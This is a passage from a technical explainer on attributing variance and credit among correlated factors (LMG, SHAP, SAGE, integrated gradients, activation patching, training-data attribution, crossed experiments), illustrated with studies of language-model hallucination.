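The missing orders are A, B, A′ and A′, B, A, which separate the two measures of rarity. The rarity group again gets half, however many copies it contains. In general, each group's total is the LMG share the group would have if it entered as one factor. An analyst who doesn't need the shares within groups can therefore calculate LMG for the groups directly.

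Huettner and Sunder apply the method to the hourly earnings of 850 German men. Their regression needs 14 columns to record the region where each man lives, and treating the columns as separate factors would give geography many chances to gain credit. Grouped together, the regions get 16.2% of R², while the group containing years of schooling, a cognitive test score and their interaction gets 33.2%. Safety tests have the same problem when one property, such as the type of hazard or the language of a prompt, needs several yes/no columns.

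Grouping only moves the choice to an earlier stage, because someone has to decide which causes belong together. If an analyst groups reasoning length with rarity in the invented dataset, on the grounds that both reflect missing knowledge, the share of leading wording rises from 32.2% to 37.8%. Analysts should therefore fix the groups before calculating the shares, and each group should correspond to something a developer could change or investigate as a unit.

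### Shares that depend on the sample

Shares can be surprising even when the factors are uncorrelated, because they depend on each factor's spread as well as its effect. Let Y = X₁ + X₂, where the two factors are independent and have the same variance. Each contributes its squared coefficient times its variance to the variance of Y, so the split is 50/50. If a new set of questions doubles the standard deviation of X₂, its variance quadruples and the split becomes 20/80, even though a one-unit rise in either factor still raises Y by one unit.

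Switching methods doesn't help when the factors are independent, because LMG, PMVD and Pratt's measure then all agree. They respond differently to the larger spread if the factors are correlated. At a correlation of 0.5, the formulas of Iooss and Prieur give a Shapley split of 34/66 after the doubling, while PMVD still gives 20/80.

Standardised coefficients have the same weakness because they are measured in units of each factor's spread. In the independent case, doubling one factor's spread changes them from 0.71 and 0.71 to 0.45 and 0.89. If a factor's share changes but its coefficient in the original units does not, this indicates that the change comes from the sample rather than the model.

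Geneticists have long argued about this problem in the case of heritability, the fraction of the variance in a trait that is associated with genetic differences in a particular population. In a 1974 article, "The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes", the biologist Richard Lewontin argued that such a fraction applies only to the population and range of environments it was measured in. If everyone grew up in identical conditions, all the remaining variation in height would be genetic, but food would still be just as important for growth.

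Lewontin thought it was even harder to divide an effect among its causes when they interact. If two people lay bricks, one can count how many each has laid, but if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, no count can divide the wall between them. In the earlier invented case, rarity and leading wording interact this way because wording matters only for rare facts. The table shows the Shapley effect of wording when half the prompts are leading and wording is independent of rarity.

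| Questions about rare facts | Share of explained variance due to wording |
|---|---|
| 10% | 4% |
| 50% | 8% |
| 90% | 37% |
| 100% | 100% |

The language model behaves identically in every row. Wording would account for all the explained variance if the test contained only rare facts, and would show no effect if it contained only common facts.

A safety-scoring experiment appears to show a similar shift. In *When No Benchmark Exists*, Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) used one language model to question the model under test and another to judge the conversation. The tested models came in three sizes, each in a safe version and a version with its tendency to refuse harmful requests removed. They then measured how strongly the safety score depended on the tested model, the questioner and the judge. The figure for the tested model was 0.518 when they compared all six models and 0.859 for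 only the safe ones.

These figures are not shares of the total variance. They are partial η² values, which compare each factor with only the variation that the regression leaves unexplained:

partial η² = factor's sum of squares / (factor's sum of squares + residual sum of squares)

Every factor's value can rise at the same time if the residual shrinks, as happened here. The table's last column converts the figures into approximate shares of the total variation.

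| Models compared | Tested model, partial η² | Questioner, partial η² | Judge, partial η² | Tested model, approximate share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six | 0.518 | 0.284 | 0.246 | 38% |
| Three without refusals | 0.771 | 0.385 | 0.397 | 60% |
| Three safe models | 0.859 | 0.734 | 0.690 | 50% |

The partial η² values for the safe models add up to 2.28. On the approximate scale, the tested model's share rises from 38% to 50%, a much smaller change than 0.518 to 0.859 suggests, and it is highest for the models without refusals. (The conversion is rough because the researchers used only questioners and judges at least as large as the tested model, so the three roles were somewhat correlated.)

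Part of the change probably comes from an interaction. Gautam and colleagues found that stronger questioners lowered the scores of safe models but hardly affected the models without refusals, whose scores were already near the minimum. When both kinds of model are present, an additive regression leaves this difference in the residual. Gautam and colleagues consider only the ranking within each set of models interpretable. The tested model ranked first in all three sets, though its interval slightly overlapped the questioner's among the safe models.

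Developers can make the shares depend less on the sample by weighting the questions to match ordinary use. In the interaction example, if half of the test questions concern rare facts but only a tenth of users' questions do, weighting lowers the share for wording from 8% to 4%. The analyst should also report the effects in their original units or, when factors interact, the falsehood rate for each combination. Readers whose users ask different questions can then recalculate the shares.

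## Comparing variance shares with interpretability attributions

The shares so far describe how the falsehood rate varies across a set of questions. Researchers also assign credit and blame using interpretability methods, which help them study how a model arrives at its outputs. Many of these methods explain one output at a time, and some attribute outputs to parts of the model or documents in its training data instead of measured factors. The difficulty is the same as in dividing R², because the contributions of inputs, model parts and documents can overlap.

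### Three choices behind every method

A method for assigning credit has to specify what receives the credit, what quantity it explains and how it treats the items it leaves out.

| Method | What receives credit | Quantity explained | Treatment of left-out items |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMG | Factors | R² across all questions | The analyst refits the regression without them |
| SHAP | Inputs of a predictor | One prediction minus the average prediction | Inferred from the known inputs, or drawn independently of them |
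| SAGE | Inputs of a predictor | Reduction in prediction error across all questions | As in SHAP |
| Integrated gradients | Inputs of a model | One output minus the output for a baseline input | All inputs move together from the baseline to their actual values |
| Activation patching | Internal components | Change in one output | Replaced with activity from another run |
| Training-data attribution | Training documents | Change in the model's error on one answer | Given less weight in training, or removed |

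The first four methods produce credits that add up to the quantity explained. Activation patching and many forms of training-data attribution measure effects that need not add up to any particular total.

*Explaining by Removing* (2020) places LMG and Shapley effects in one framework with many newer methods because they all compare results with and without a feature. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) further break down the choices involved in methods that explain single predictions, and conclude that every such method makes assumptions. They cite an earlier comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

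In LMG, the analyst can leave out a factor simply by running a smaller regression. SHAP explains a trained model that needs a value for every input, so the analyst has to replace the omitted input with something. Most of the disagreement about SHAP is about what that replacement should be.

### SHAP and its two forms

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, explains why one prediction differs from the average prediction. The predictor f could be the regression on rarity, leading wording and reasoning length. SHAP starts from the average prediction, reveals the inputs one at a time and credits each with the change in the expected prediction. It then averages these credits over every order, so that

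f(x) = average prediction + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_d

where φⱼ is the SHAP value of input j. At each step, SHAP needs the expected prediction when only a set S of the inputs is known. There are two ways to define it:

- Conditional: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]
- Interventional: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)], with the remaining inputs drawn independently of x_S

Suppose the only known input is reasoning length, and the reasoning is long. Conditional SHAP averages the predictions for questions with long reasoning, most of which concern rare facts. Interventional SHAP keeps the reasoning long but draws rarity and wording from all questions, regardless of their reasoning length.

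The two forms disagree even about the simplest predictor, f = x₁, if a second input x₂ has a correlation of ρ with the first. Let both inputs be standardised and jointly normal. In the conditional form, learning x₂ first moves the expected prediction from 0 to ρx₂. Learning it second changes nothing, because x₁ already determines the prediction. The average is ρx₂/2, and x₁ gets the remaining x₁ − ρx₂/2. In the interventional form, x₂ gets 0 and x₁ gets x₁. Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, gives the conditional value for any linear predictor with two inputs:

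φ₂ = β₂x₂ + (ρ/2)(β₁x₂ − β₂x₁)

The disagreement can be large for a single question. Suppose x₁ is rarity and x₂ is reasoning length, with a correlation of 0.8, and the model reasons for two standard deviations longer than usual on a question of average rarity. The prediction depends only on rarity, so it is exactly average, but conditional SHAP gives +0.8 to reasoning length and −0.8 to rarity. A reader could easily conclude from these values that the long reasoning had raised the predicted risk.

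Analysts also need to check which form their software computes. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) points out that KernelSHAP, a popular algorithm, is defined conditionally but draws the missing inputs independently, so its results are effectively interventional.

### From single predictions to variance shares

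Averaging SHAP values over all questions doesn't give variance shares, because each input's average is zero. *Explaining black box decisions by Shapley cohort refinement* (2019) solves this for a version of conditional SHAP by squaring the value function, which makes the averages equal the unnormalised Shapley effects. Another solution is to use the covariance of each input's SHAP value with the prediction. The SHAP values add up to the prediction minus a constant, so these covariances add up to the variance of the prediction.

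For the conditional form, take one order of entry in which input j follows the set S. Its gain is E[f | S and j] − E[f | S]. For any set A, E[f | A] is the best prediction of f from A, and the error that remains is uncorrelated with it. Therefore

Cov(E[f | A], f) = Var(E[f | A])

and the covariance of the gain with the prediction is

Var(E[f | S and j]) − Var(E[f | S])

This is the increase in explained variance when j is added to S. Averaging it over every order of adding the inputs, then dividing by the variance of f, gives the Shapley effect of j. In the example of f = x₁, the covariance of ρx₂/2 with x₁ is ρ²/2, which is the Shapley effect of x₂ in Shapley's joke.

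For the interventional form, suppose the predictor is linear. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, give the SHAP value as the coefficient times the input's distance from its average, which is βⱼxⱼ for standardised inputs. Its covariance with the prediction is

Cov(βⱼXⱼ, f) = βⱼ × Cov(Xⱼ, f) = βⱼ × rⱼ

where rⱼ is the factor's correlation with the outcome. The last step holds because the regression's errors are uncorrelated with the factors, so a factor has the same covariance with the prediction as with the outcome. The result is Pratt's measure.

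In the invented dataset, the interventional form therefore gives the Pratt values of 0.325 for rarity, 0.165 for leading wording and 0 for reasoning length. If the factors are jointly normal, the conditional form gives their LMG values. So an analyst who moves from regression to SHAP still has to choose between LMG and Pratt's measure.

Most published SHAP rankings use neither covariance. They average the absolute SHAP values, which gives a third set of percentages:

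| | Rarity | Leading wording | Reasoning length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional, covariance (LMG) | 45.8% | 32.2% | 22.0% |
| Conditional, average absolute value | 40.4% | 36.9% | 22.8% |
| Interventional, covariance (Pratt) | 66.3% | 33.7% | 0% |
| Interventional, average absolute value | 62.5% | 37.5% | 0% |

The form of SHAP used matters more here than how its values are summarised, but percentages computed from absolute SHAP values are still not shares of variance. *Regional Explanations* (2026) likewise considers it less clear what SHAP values for single predictions measure than what Shapley effects measure.

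### SAGE and integrated gradients

SAGE (Shapley additive global importance), which Ian Covert, Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2020, divides the predictor's accuracy instead of its output. It values a set of inputs by how much knowing them reduces the average error:

v(S) = error of the average prediction − error of E[f | S]

*Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) shows that this is close to dividing variance. The variance explained by a set of inputs is a constant minus the expected squared difference between the full prediction and the prediction from that set. Replacing the squared difference with another measure of error extends the idea to yes/no labels. SAGE also measures error against the actual outcomes. With squared error and the best possible predictor, it divides the same explained variance as Shapley effects, so it would give the LMG values in the invented dataset.

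SAGE and SHAP attributions differ when the predictor is wrong. Suppose someone adds 0.2 times a column of random numbers to the risk score. The column influences every prediction, so SHAP assigns it credit, and its Shapley effect is 0.04 / 0.53, or about 8% of the variance of the score. Its SAGE value is −0.04 because it makes the predictions less accurate. Developers can use SHAP to find what drives the score and SAGE to find which inputs help predict falsehoods.

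Integrated gradients is a method for models whose output changes smoothly with their inputs. The gradient ∂f/∂xⱼ is the rate at which the output changes as input j changes slightly. The method moves all the inputs together in a straight line from a baseline x′ to their actual values x and averages the gradient along the way:

IGⱼ = (xⱼ − x′ⱼ) × average of ∂f/∂xⱼ between x′ and x

The integrated gradients attributions add up to f(x) − f(x′), where x′ is the baseline. For a linear predictor, the gradient with respect to input j is always βⱼ, so integrated gradients and interventional SHAP give identical attributions if the baseline is the average input. The covariance of each input's attribution with the prediction is again Pratt's measure.

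The choice of baseline matters. Sarpong and Commey list several options: an input of all zeros, the population average, random training examples, and altered versions of the input, such as a paraphrase of a sentence. In a language model, the inputs are vectors that represent tokens, so a straight line from a baseline to the input passes through blends that don't correspond to any actual word.

### The argument over the two forms of SHAP

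Dominik Janzing, Lenon Minorics and Patrick Blöbaum made a causal argument for interventional SHAP in 2019. They distinguish properties in the world from the numbers fed to a predictor. Rarity may lengthen the model's reasoning in the world, but someone can enter any reasoning length into the risk score without changing the rarity input. Setting one input therefore leaves the distribution of the others unchanged, as interventional SHAP assumes. Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics accept this argument in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023).

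Rozenfeld goes further and calls the conditional form fundamentally flawed because, with two inputs, it averages the attributions from two opposite causal directions. In the example of f = x₁, reasoning length should get no credit if rarity causes length, and ρx₂ if length causes rarity. Conditional SHAP gives it the average, ρx₂/2, even though length cannot cause rarity here because training comes before reasoning.

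This argument is strong as an account of how the risk score uses its inputs, but weaker as an account of false answers. If rarity acts only through reasoning length, its coefficient is zero, so interventional SHAP, like PMVD, assigns it no credit even though it is a root cause. Rozenfeld's objection also assumes that every explanation is causal, but a developer who wants to know what long reasoning indicates about an answer is asking about association.

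In a paper first released in 2019, Kjersti Aas, Martin Jullum and Anders Løland treat the conditional expectation as the correct target and independent draws as a poor approximation to it when inputs are correlated. Their methods estimate how the missing inputs vary given the known ones, for example by assuming a multivariate normal distribution.

The main practical argument for the conditional form is that independent draws create impossible cases. Rozenfeld, despite favouring the interventional form, gives the example of someone under 16 with a driving licence. No such case appears in the training data, so the predictor's output for it may be arbitrary, yet that output affects the explanation. Kumar and colleagues describe how other researchers exploited this to hide discrimination, building models that discriminated on realistic inputs but behaved differently on the artificial combinations.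 The explanations made these models look fair.

Chen and colleagues argue that the right form of SHAP values depends on the purpose. They trained a predictor of loan defaults and let hypothetical applicants change up to ten features to the average value, in order of their SHAP values. The predicted risk fell much further when applicants followed the interventional ranking. The interventional form, which Chen and colleagues call "true to the model", therefore suits an applicant who wants to know how to change the bank's decision.

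Their second test used real measurements of gene activity from leukaemia patients. They simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, fitted a lasso regression and ranked the genes. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40, because the lasso tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and conditional SHAP spreads credit to the rest. They call this being "true to the data". The ranking does not show that any particular gene is a cause, but it helps when researchers will test the candidates afterwards, since missing a real cause may be worse than testing a gene that has no effect.

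Conditional SHAP can credit an input that the predictor never receives. Chen and colleagues predicted five-year mortality from four measures that did not include body mass index, but conditional SHAP still credited body mass index because it correlates with those measures. An auditor could use this to check whether a predictor relies indirectly on a sensitive property that its designers left out.

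*Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (Michiels, De Vos and Suykens, 2023) shows that two people may need different explanations of the same formula. Let f = x₁ again. If x₁ is a previous conviction and x₂ is race, a defendant needs to know that the predictor doesn't use race. If x₁ is a high heart rate and x₂ is obesity, a patient may benefit from learning that losing weight could lower their heart rate and therefore the predicted risk.

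Their solution splits each conditional SHAP value into an interventional part and a part that comes from dependence on other inputs. In this example, all of ρx₂/2 comes from dependence. This split lets the defendant and the patient read the same output correctly, but the hospital advice still needs more than a correlation to show that obesity raises heart rate.

Kumar and colleagues reject both forms as a general measure of importance. The conditional form requires a model of how all the inputs vary together, and its results change when the analyst adds a redundant input. The interventional form depends on the predictor's behaviour in cases that never arise. They also object that, even with independent inputs, a predictor that multiplies several inputs that each average zero gives every input the same SHAP value, however extreme its own value is. They also cite a study in which many data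 scientists misunderstood SHAP results but relied on them to judge whether a model was ready for use.

Taufiq and colleagues propose a compromise called ManifoldShap. It sets the known inputs as the interventional form does, but averages only over combinations that fall in a chosen region, usually where real data lie:

v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S), X in the region]

Here, "do" means setting the inputs rather than observing them. The method prevents the manipulation described above, and in experiments it was much less sensitive to changes in how the inputs vary than earlier methods that stay within the data. The analyst has to train a classifier to recognise the region, and the attributions depend on where its boundary lies.

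### Suppressors and an impossibility result

Suppressors are also a problem for attribution methods. In 2023, Rick Wilming, Leo Kieslich, Benedict Clark and Stefan Haufe worked out how a range of methods treat a suppressor in a small linear problem. Most gave it importance even though it had no relation to the outcome.

The earlier case of a phrase count contaminated by prompt length shows how much depends on the summary. Prompt length has no correlation with the falsehood rate, but its coefficient is −0.47. If the two inputs are jointly normal, its credit is:

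| | Average absolute value | Covariance with the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional SHAP | 37.5% | 0% |
| Conditional SHAP | 26% | 18% |

The 37.5% correctly reflects that the predictor uses prompt length. It would mislead a developer who took it as a reason to shorten prompts, because the predictor may use length only to correct the phrase count.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Blair Bilodeau, Natasha Jaques, Pang Wei Koh and Been Kim, 2024) proves a more general limit for attribution methods that are both complete and linear, such as SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the prediction minus a baseline, and linear if its attributions for the sum of two models are the sums of its attributions for each model. For moderately rich classes of models, such methods can do no better than random guessing at some common tasks,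 including working out how a small change to an input would affect the output. The theorem is more specific than Sarpong and Commey's summary, which says that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements.

Two predictors with a single input illustrate the problem. Let x be standard normal, and compare f(x) = x with g(x) = x − x² at x = 1. The first predicts 1 against an average of 0, and the second predicts 0 against an average of −1, so the SHAP value is 1 in both cases. But a small increase in x raises the first prediction and lowers the second. A developer who wants to know the effect of a slightly more leading prompt should change the prompt and run the model again, which is the sort of direct test that Bilodeau and colleagues recommend.

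### A hallucination study with overlapping inputs

*PHRBENCH* (2026) tests whether language models recover from a false premise in the prompt. One prompt contains the false claim that dry heat kills microorganisms by depriving the inside of the cell of oxygen, followed by a question about how dry heat kills them. The study counts a response as a success if it explicitly corrects the premise and gives the right answer, in this case oxidation. Of the 18 models, 11 succeeded in fewer than 10% of their responses.

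The researchers then predicted success from 24 features of each prompt, using a predictor built from 420 small decision trees. It worked well on questions that it had not seen, with an AUROC of 0.847. They ranked the features by average absolute SHAP value, and the three at the top all measured length:

| Feature | Share of SHAP credit |
|---|---|
| Total prompt length | 20.75% |
| Length of the answer options | 8.78% |
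| Question length | 8.76% |
| Length of the false premise (ranked 11th) | 3.40% |

The study defines the total prompt length as the combined length of the other three. The four columns therefore contain only three pieces of information, and each column is exactly predictable from the rest. Suppose that a predictor uses a × total length + b × question length. It could make identical predictions without the total:

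a × total + b × question = (a + b) × question + a × premise + a × options

Interventional SHAP would credit total length in the first version and give it none in the second. Decision trees split prompts by whichever column separates them best at each step, so the 20.75% partly reflects how the software built the trees and is not good evidence that total length matters more than the length of the question.

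Weak SHAP interactions between features don't rule out strong correlations between them. A linear predictor that adds two identical columns has no interaction between them, although their correlation is 1. The study interprets weak interactions as a sign that the features "decouple" and capture largely complementary aspects of the prompt, but the largest interaction it found was between total prompt length and question length.

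The four length measures together receive 41.7% of the credit. This combined share may be too high for length as a group, because SHAP values of opposite sign can partly cancel within a prompt. The analyst could add the four SHAP values for each prompt and average the absolute sums, or drop the total and refit the predictor. Other high-ranking features, such as the number of entities in the prompt (7.93%), probably also rise with length. The study warns against reading its SHAP values as causal effects. Its evidence supports the claim that some form of prompt length helps predict recovery from a false premise, a narrower outcome than hallucination in general.

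### What a regression on outputs cannot show

A regression on a language model's outputs can show that false answers are more common for rare facts, but not which parts of the model produce them or which documents led the model to learn a false claim. It also can't detect the effect of anything that stays the same for every question, such as a company's instruction never to admit ignorance. Activation patching can measure the effect of such an instruction, because the researcher can record the model's activations without the instruction and insert them into a run that includes it.

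In *Latent Debate*, Chen, Yin and Toni (2025) asked models to judge whether statements were true or false. A model processes text in successive layers, and at each layer before the last, the researchers measured how strongly its internal state pointed towards "True" or "False". They trained a classifier to detect wrong judgements from features of these measurements and used SHAP to rank the features. The best predictor of a wrong judgement was strong disagreement in the middle layers, which the output does not show. Two statements could have equally rare subjects and get the same answer, yet differ in how much disagreement they produce in those layers.

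That finding is still an association. Neighbouring layers also tend to have similar states, so dividing credit among them with SHAP raises the same questions as dividing it between rarity and reasoning length. Changing a component directly gives better evidence of what it does, but redundancy can distort that evidence too.

### Redundant components

Ablating a component removes its contribution, usually by setting it to zero or to its average. Activation patching is more selective because it replaces only the activity that differs between two runs. Both methods can miss a component that has a substitute. If either of two components is enough to produce a false answer, the error disappears only when both are removed, so each looks irrelevant when tested alone.

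Ablating a single component is like measuring a factor's unique contribution to R², which is also small when another factor can supply the same information. Disabling both components and then restoring one, which brings back the whole error, is like entering a factor first in the regression. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) describes a feature's Shapley value as a weighted average of its leave-one-out scores over smaller sets of features, and the same kind of average would give each of these components half the credit.

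Two components can be substitutes on a single prompt, so this redundancy doesn't depend on correlation across questions. The researcher can also disable any combination of components and observe the result, whereas someone with a table of past outputs can only use the combinations that occurred.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured the problem in GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model whose behaviour on one task is well documented. Given a sentence in which Mary and John go to the store and John gives a drink to someone, the model should continue with "Mary". Three of its attention heads, components that move information between tokens, play a large part in supplying the name. The model scores the correct name 2.57 higher than the incorrect one, and removing all three heads lowers this margin only to 2.29.

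The margin barely falls because eight backup heads roughly triple their contribution, from 0.57 to 1.68. When Gong and colleagues removed the three main heads but held the backups at their normal activity, the margin fell by a further 0.57, for a total loss of 0.85, three times the loss from the simple ablation. Removing the main and backup heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

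To find backups, they measure each head's effect in the intact model and again with the main heads removed, then rank the heads by how much the effect grows. They prove that a completely dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component in every test of single components in the intact model. The growth in a component's effect, by contrast, equals the sum of all its interactions with the removed set.

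| Method | Chance of ranking a known backup above another head |
|---|---|
| Ablating one head at a time | 60% |
| Best method using only the intact model | 67% |
| Growth after removing the main heads | 94% |

When Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads, chosen because removing them did similar damage, the last figure fell to about 40%, so the method was detecting substitutes for the particular heads removed. The method's main limitation is that the researcher must already know which heads are the main ones.

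Dormant backups account for only some of the apparent compensation. Some heads in GPT-2 small make the correct name less likely, and this effect weakens when the main heads are removed, which also limits the damage. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) finds that this opposition already exists in the intact model, and that all seven heads following its proposed rule on this task oppose the correct name in this way. An ablation therefore measures the net effect of removing a component and of everything that changes in response. That may be the right quantity for a developer who plans to disable the component, but it understates how much the component contributes in normal operation.

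### Near-duplicate training documents

Training-data attribution asks which documents are responsible for an output. The most direct test is to retrain the model without a document, which is usually too expensive to repeat for each one. Influence functions, as *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) explains, instead estimate the effect of giving one training example slightly more weight. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, write the influence of document d on the answer to question q as

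influence(d, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(d)

L is the model's error, and its gradient ∇L measures how the error changes with the parameters. The matrix H describes how the training error curves around the current parameters. The influence is large if learning from the document would move the parameters in a direction that also reduces the error on the answer.

Near-duplicates hide influence from a leave-one-out test, as backup heads do. If 50 documents make the same false claim and one is removed, the model can still learn the claim from the other 49. Each document therefore appears to have almost no influence, and the 50 results sum to almost nothing, although removing all 50 documents might eliminate the false answer.

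Data Shapley, which Amirata Ghorbani and James Zou proposed in 2019, averages each document's contribution over the orders in which documents could enter the training data. Near-duplicates split the credit, so each of the 50 equivalent documents gets 2% of the credit for their claim, while a document that is the only source of another claim gets all the credit for that one. In a ranking of single documents, the sources of the most repeated claim could therefore appear near the bottom. Grouping the copies before ranking avoids this, much as grouping two measures of rarity does in a regression.

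Yu and colleagues tested how repetition affects several influence methods. They trained the open model Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught each one. They then asked the model about a fact and checked what fraction of its N documents appeared among the N highest-ranked. With 50 facts, random ranking would find about 2% for any N.

| Method | 1 document per fact | 50 documents per fact |
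|---|---|---|
| TRAK | about 90% | under 10% |
| EK-FAC | 70% | 45% |

The documents for each fact differed in wording and examples, so the problem also occurs with documents that are not exact copies. When the researchers added irrelevant documents that imitated the form of the questions, TRAK found almost none of the correct documents. A simple keyword search did well throughout, though the invented facts contained distinctive words that made searching easy.

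Part of the failure comes from how these methods score a document. They average over all its tokens, although only a few of them state the fact. The usual measure of error also shrinks the signal from those few tokens when the model predicts them confidently:

gradient of the usual error = (1 − p) × gradient of the log-odds error

Here p is the probability the model gives to the correct token. At p = 0.99, the signal is a hundredth as large as it would be with log-odds. Repetition probably makes this worse, since a model trained on a fact 50 times is likely to predict it with more confidence. In one test with 50 documents per fact, switching to log-odds and counting only each document's ten highest-scoring tokens raised the fraction found from 1% to 100%.

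A document can therefore have a low influence score and still belong to a group that strongly shaped the model. *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity* (2025) gives an example from a small model trained on questions and answers. The similarity between the model's answer and the record's answer, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.499 for a record with near-duplicates, 0.086 for a record included once and 0.062 for a record left out of training.

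Random variation in training also adds uncertainty. Training twice on the same data can produce different models because the starting parameters and the order of the examples vary. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines influence as a change in the distribution of outputs over many training runs. A document's effect on the average output may be small compared with the differences between runs, and some documents change the spread of outputs without changing the average.

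Document rankings, like variance shares, depend on the test prompts. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traced how 200 training examples influenced a model's refusals. Influence scores from two sets of harmful prompts had a rank correlation of 0.86, but the correlation fell to between 0.63 and 0.72 when one of the sets also contained harmless prompts. A developer looking for documents that weaken refusals should therefore choose test prompts that match the failure of interest, group near-duplicate documents, and check the highest-ranked groups by retraining without them.

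## Separating the factors by experiment

An experiment can remove the mixed term, which an analyst of recorded outputs has to divide among correlated factors. The experimenter decides which prompts are leading and how much the model may reason, so that these factors vary independently of the rest. Wording is easy to control this way, reasoning length is harder, and rarity is hardest because varying it requires training a model.

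### What random assignment removes

Suppose a developer takes the questions in the invented dataset and reassigns the levels of leading wording among them at random. Nobody can then predict a question's wording from its rarity, so the correlation ρ is 0 and the mixed term 2β₁β₂ρ disappears. If the coefficients of rarity and wording are causal effects and reasoning length has no effect, the variance changes as follows:

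| | As recorded | Wording assigned at random |
|---|---|---|
| Rarity's own term | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Leading wording's own term | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Mixed term | 0.15 | 0 |
| Error | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| R² | 0.49 | 0.40 |

With only these two factors in the regression, rarity now accounts for 73.5% of the explained variance and leading wording for 26.5%, whichever method divides it. (Reasoning length needs separate treatment, because the model still reasons for longer about rare facts.)

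The experiment produced a set of questions in which the 0.15 of variance doesn't exist, so it hasn't settled how to divide that variance between the factors. In ordinary use, rare facts and leading wording still occur together, so the mixed term comes back and dividing it still takes a convention. A developer can carry over the coefficients from the experiment.

Random assignment also keeps unmeasured causes from biasing those coefficients. A developer could get ρ = 0 without it by discarding prompts until each level of rarity had equal numbers of leading and neutral ones. But if people who write leading prompts also ask harder questions, the coefficient of wording would still include the effect of that difficulty. Assigning the wording at random removes its correlation with difficulty, even if nobody has measured difficulty.

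With 100 questions, random assignment typically leaves a chance correlation of about 0.1 in either direction. Asking every question in every wording makes the correlation exactly zero. Medical researchers can rarely do this, because one drug can change how a patient responds to the next, but a developer can start a fresh conversation for each version.

### A crossed experiment

In a crossed experiment, every level of one factor occurs with every level of the others. A developer studying the three factors could use this design:

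| Factor | Levels | How the developer sets it |
|---|---|---|
| Rarity | Five bands, from very rare to very common | Samples 100 questions from each band |
| Wording | Neutral, mildly leading, strongly leading | Writes every question in all three versions |
| Reasoning budget | No reasoning, 512 tokens, 4,096 tokens | Runs every version at every budget |

With four attempts at each combination, this takes 500 × 3 × 3 × 4 = 18,000 answers. The developer should write several templates for each level of wording and assign them to questions at random, so that the estimated effect of leading wording doesn't depend on a single phrase.

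The developer varies wording and budget on the same question, so their measured effects are causal. So is their interaction, for example whether leading wording adds fewer falsehoods when the model reasons for longer. The effect of rarity comes from comparing different questions. Its share is easy to calculate because rarity is now uncorrelated with wording and budget, but that share may include the effects of other differences, since rare facts may also be more intricate or have more plausible wrong answers. The developer can establish that leading wording raises falsehoods by 20 points in the rarest band and by 2 in the most common, but not that rarity causes the gap.

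Extra attempts don't help much with rarity either, because there are still only 100 questions in each band.

Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, ran an experiment close to this design. Each of their 2,925 questions describes a scientist in terms that fit two similar people, then adds one fact that rules out one of them. In one version the prompt gave only the two names, so the model had to recall the relevant facts. In the other it also contained both scientists' profiles. Each model answered both versions at low and high reasoning effort, with these error rates:

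| Model | Names only, low effort | Names only, high effort | Profiles supplied, low effort | Profiles supplied, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.90% | 6.22% | 0.17% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.76% | 10.26% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.50% | 3.15% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37.23% | 10.56% | 3.38% | 0% |

Effort and access to the facts clearly interact. Higher effort lowered Claude's error rate by 17.7 percentage points when it had to recall the facts, but by only 0.2 points when the prompt supplied them. The DeepSeek row is weaker evidence about effort because it compares a chat mode with a reasoning mode, and these may differ in more than the amount of reasoning. Gemini helped write the questions, so its low error rates may not be comparable with the other models' rates.

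Experiments on wording also need a control edit, because any edit to a prompt can change the answer. In *When the Wrong Key Wins*, Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) took 91 questions about scientists that a Llama model had got wrong. In each question, they found one phrase that pushed the model towards the wrong name and one that pushed it towards the right name. They neutralised a phrase by replacing its words' input vectors with the model's average vector. As a control, they did the same to random phrases of equal length.

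| Phrase neutralised | Correct answers | Correct answers with random phrases instead |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.9% | – |
| The one favouring the wrong name | 52.4% | 38.0% |
| The one favouring the right name | 15.4% | 32.5% |
| Both | 25.9% | 27.7% |

The effects of neutralising the two phrases very nearly add up when measured against neutralising random phrases in the same places. The separate effects are +14.4 and −17.1 points, which sum to −2.7, and the joint effect is −1.8. Measured against the unedited prompt, the two phrases appear to interact, because the separate effects of +14.5 and −22.5 sum to −8.0 while the joint effect is −12.0. However, neutralising random phrases in both places produced a loss of 10.2 points by itself.

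### Why rarity needs its own manipulation

Hu and colleagues also checked whether the models simply favoured famous people. The wrong scientist was the more famous one in 61.3% of the questions, judging by Wikipedia page views, article length and links. Every model made fewer errors on those questions. GPT-5.2 at high effort got 8.2% of them wrong, compared with 13.5% of the rest.

This doesn't show that frequency in the training data is harmless. The model may be more likely to answer with a famous scientist, but it is also more likely to have learned the fact that rules that scientist out. Because fame changes both likelihoods at once, crossing prompts with budgets can't separate their effects. That requires changing the training data or finding comparisons that hold one constant.

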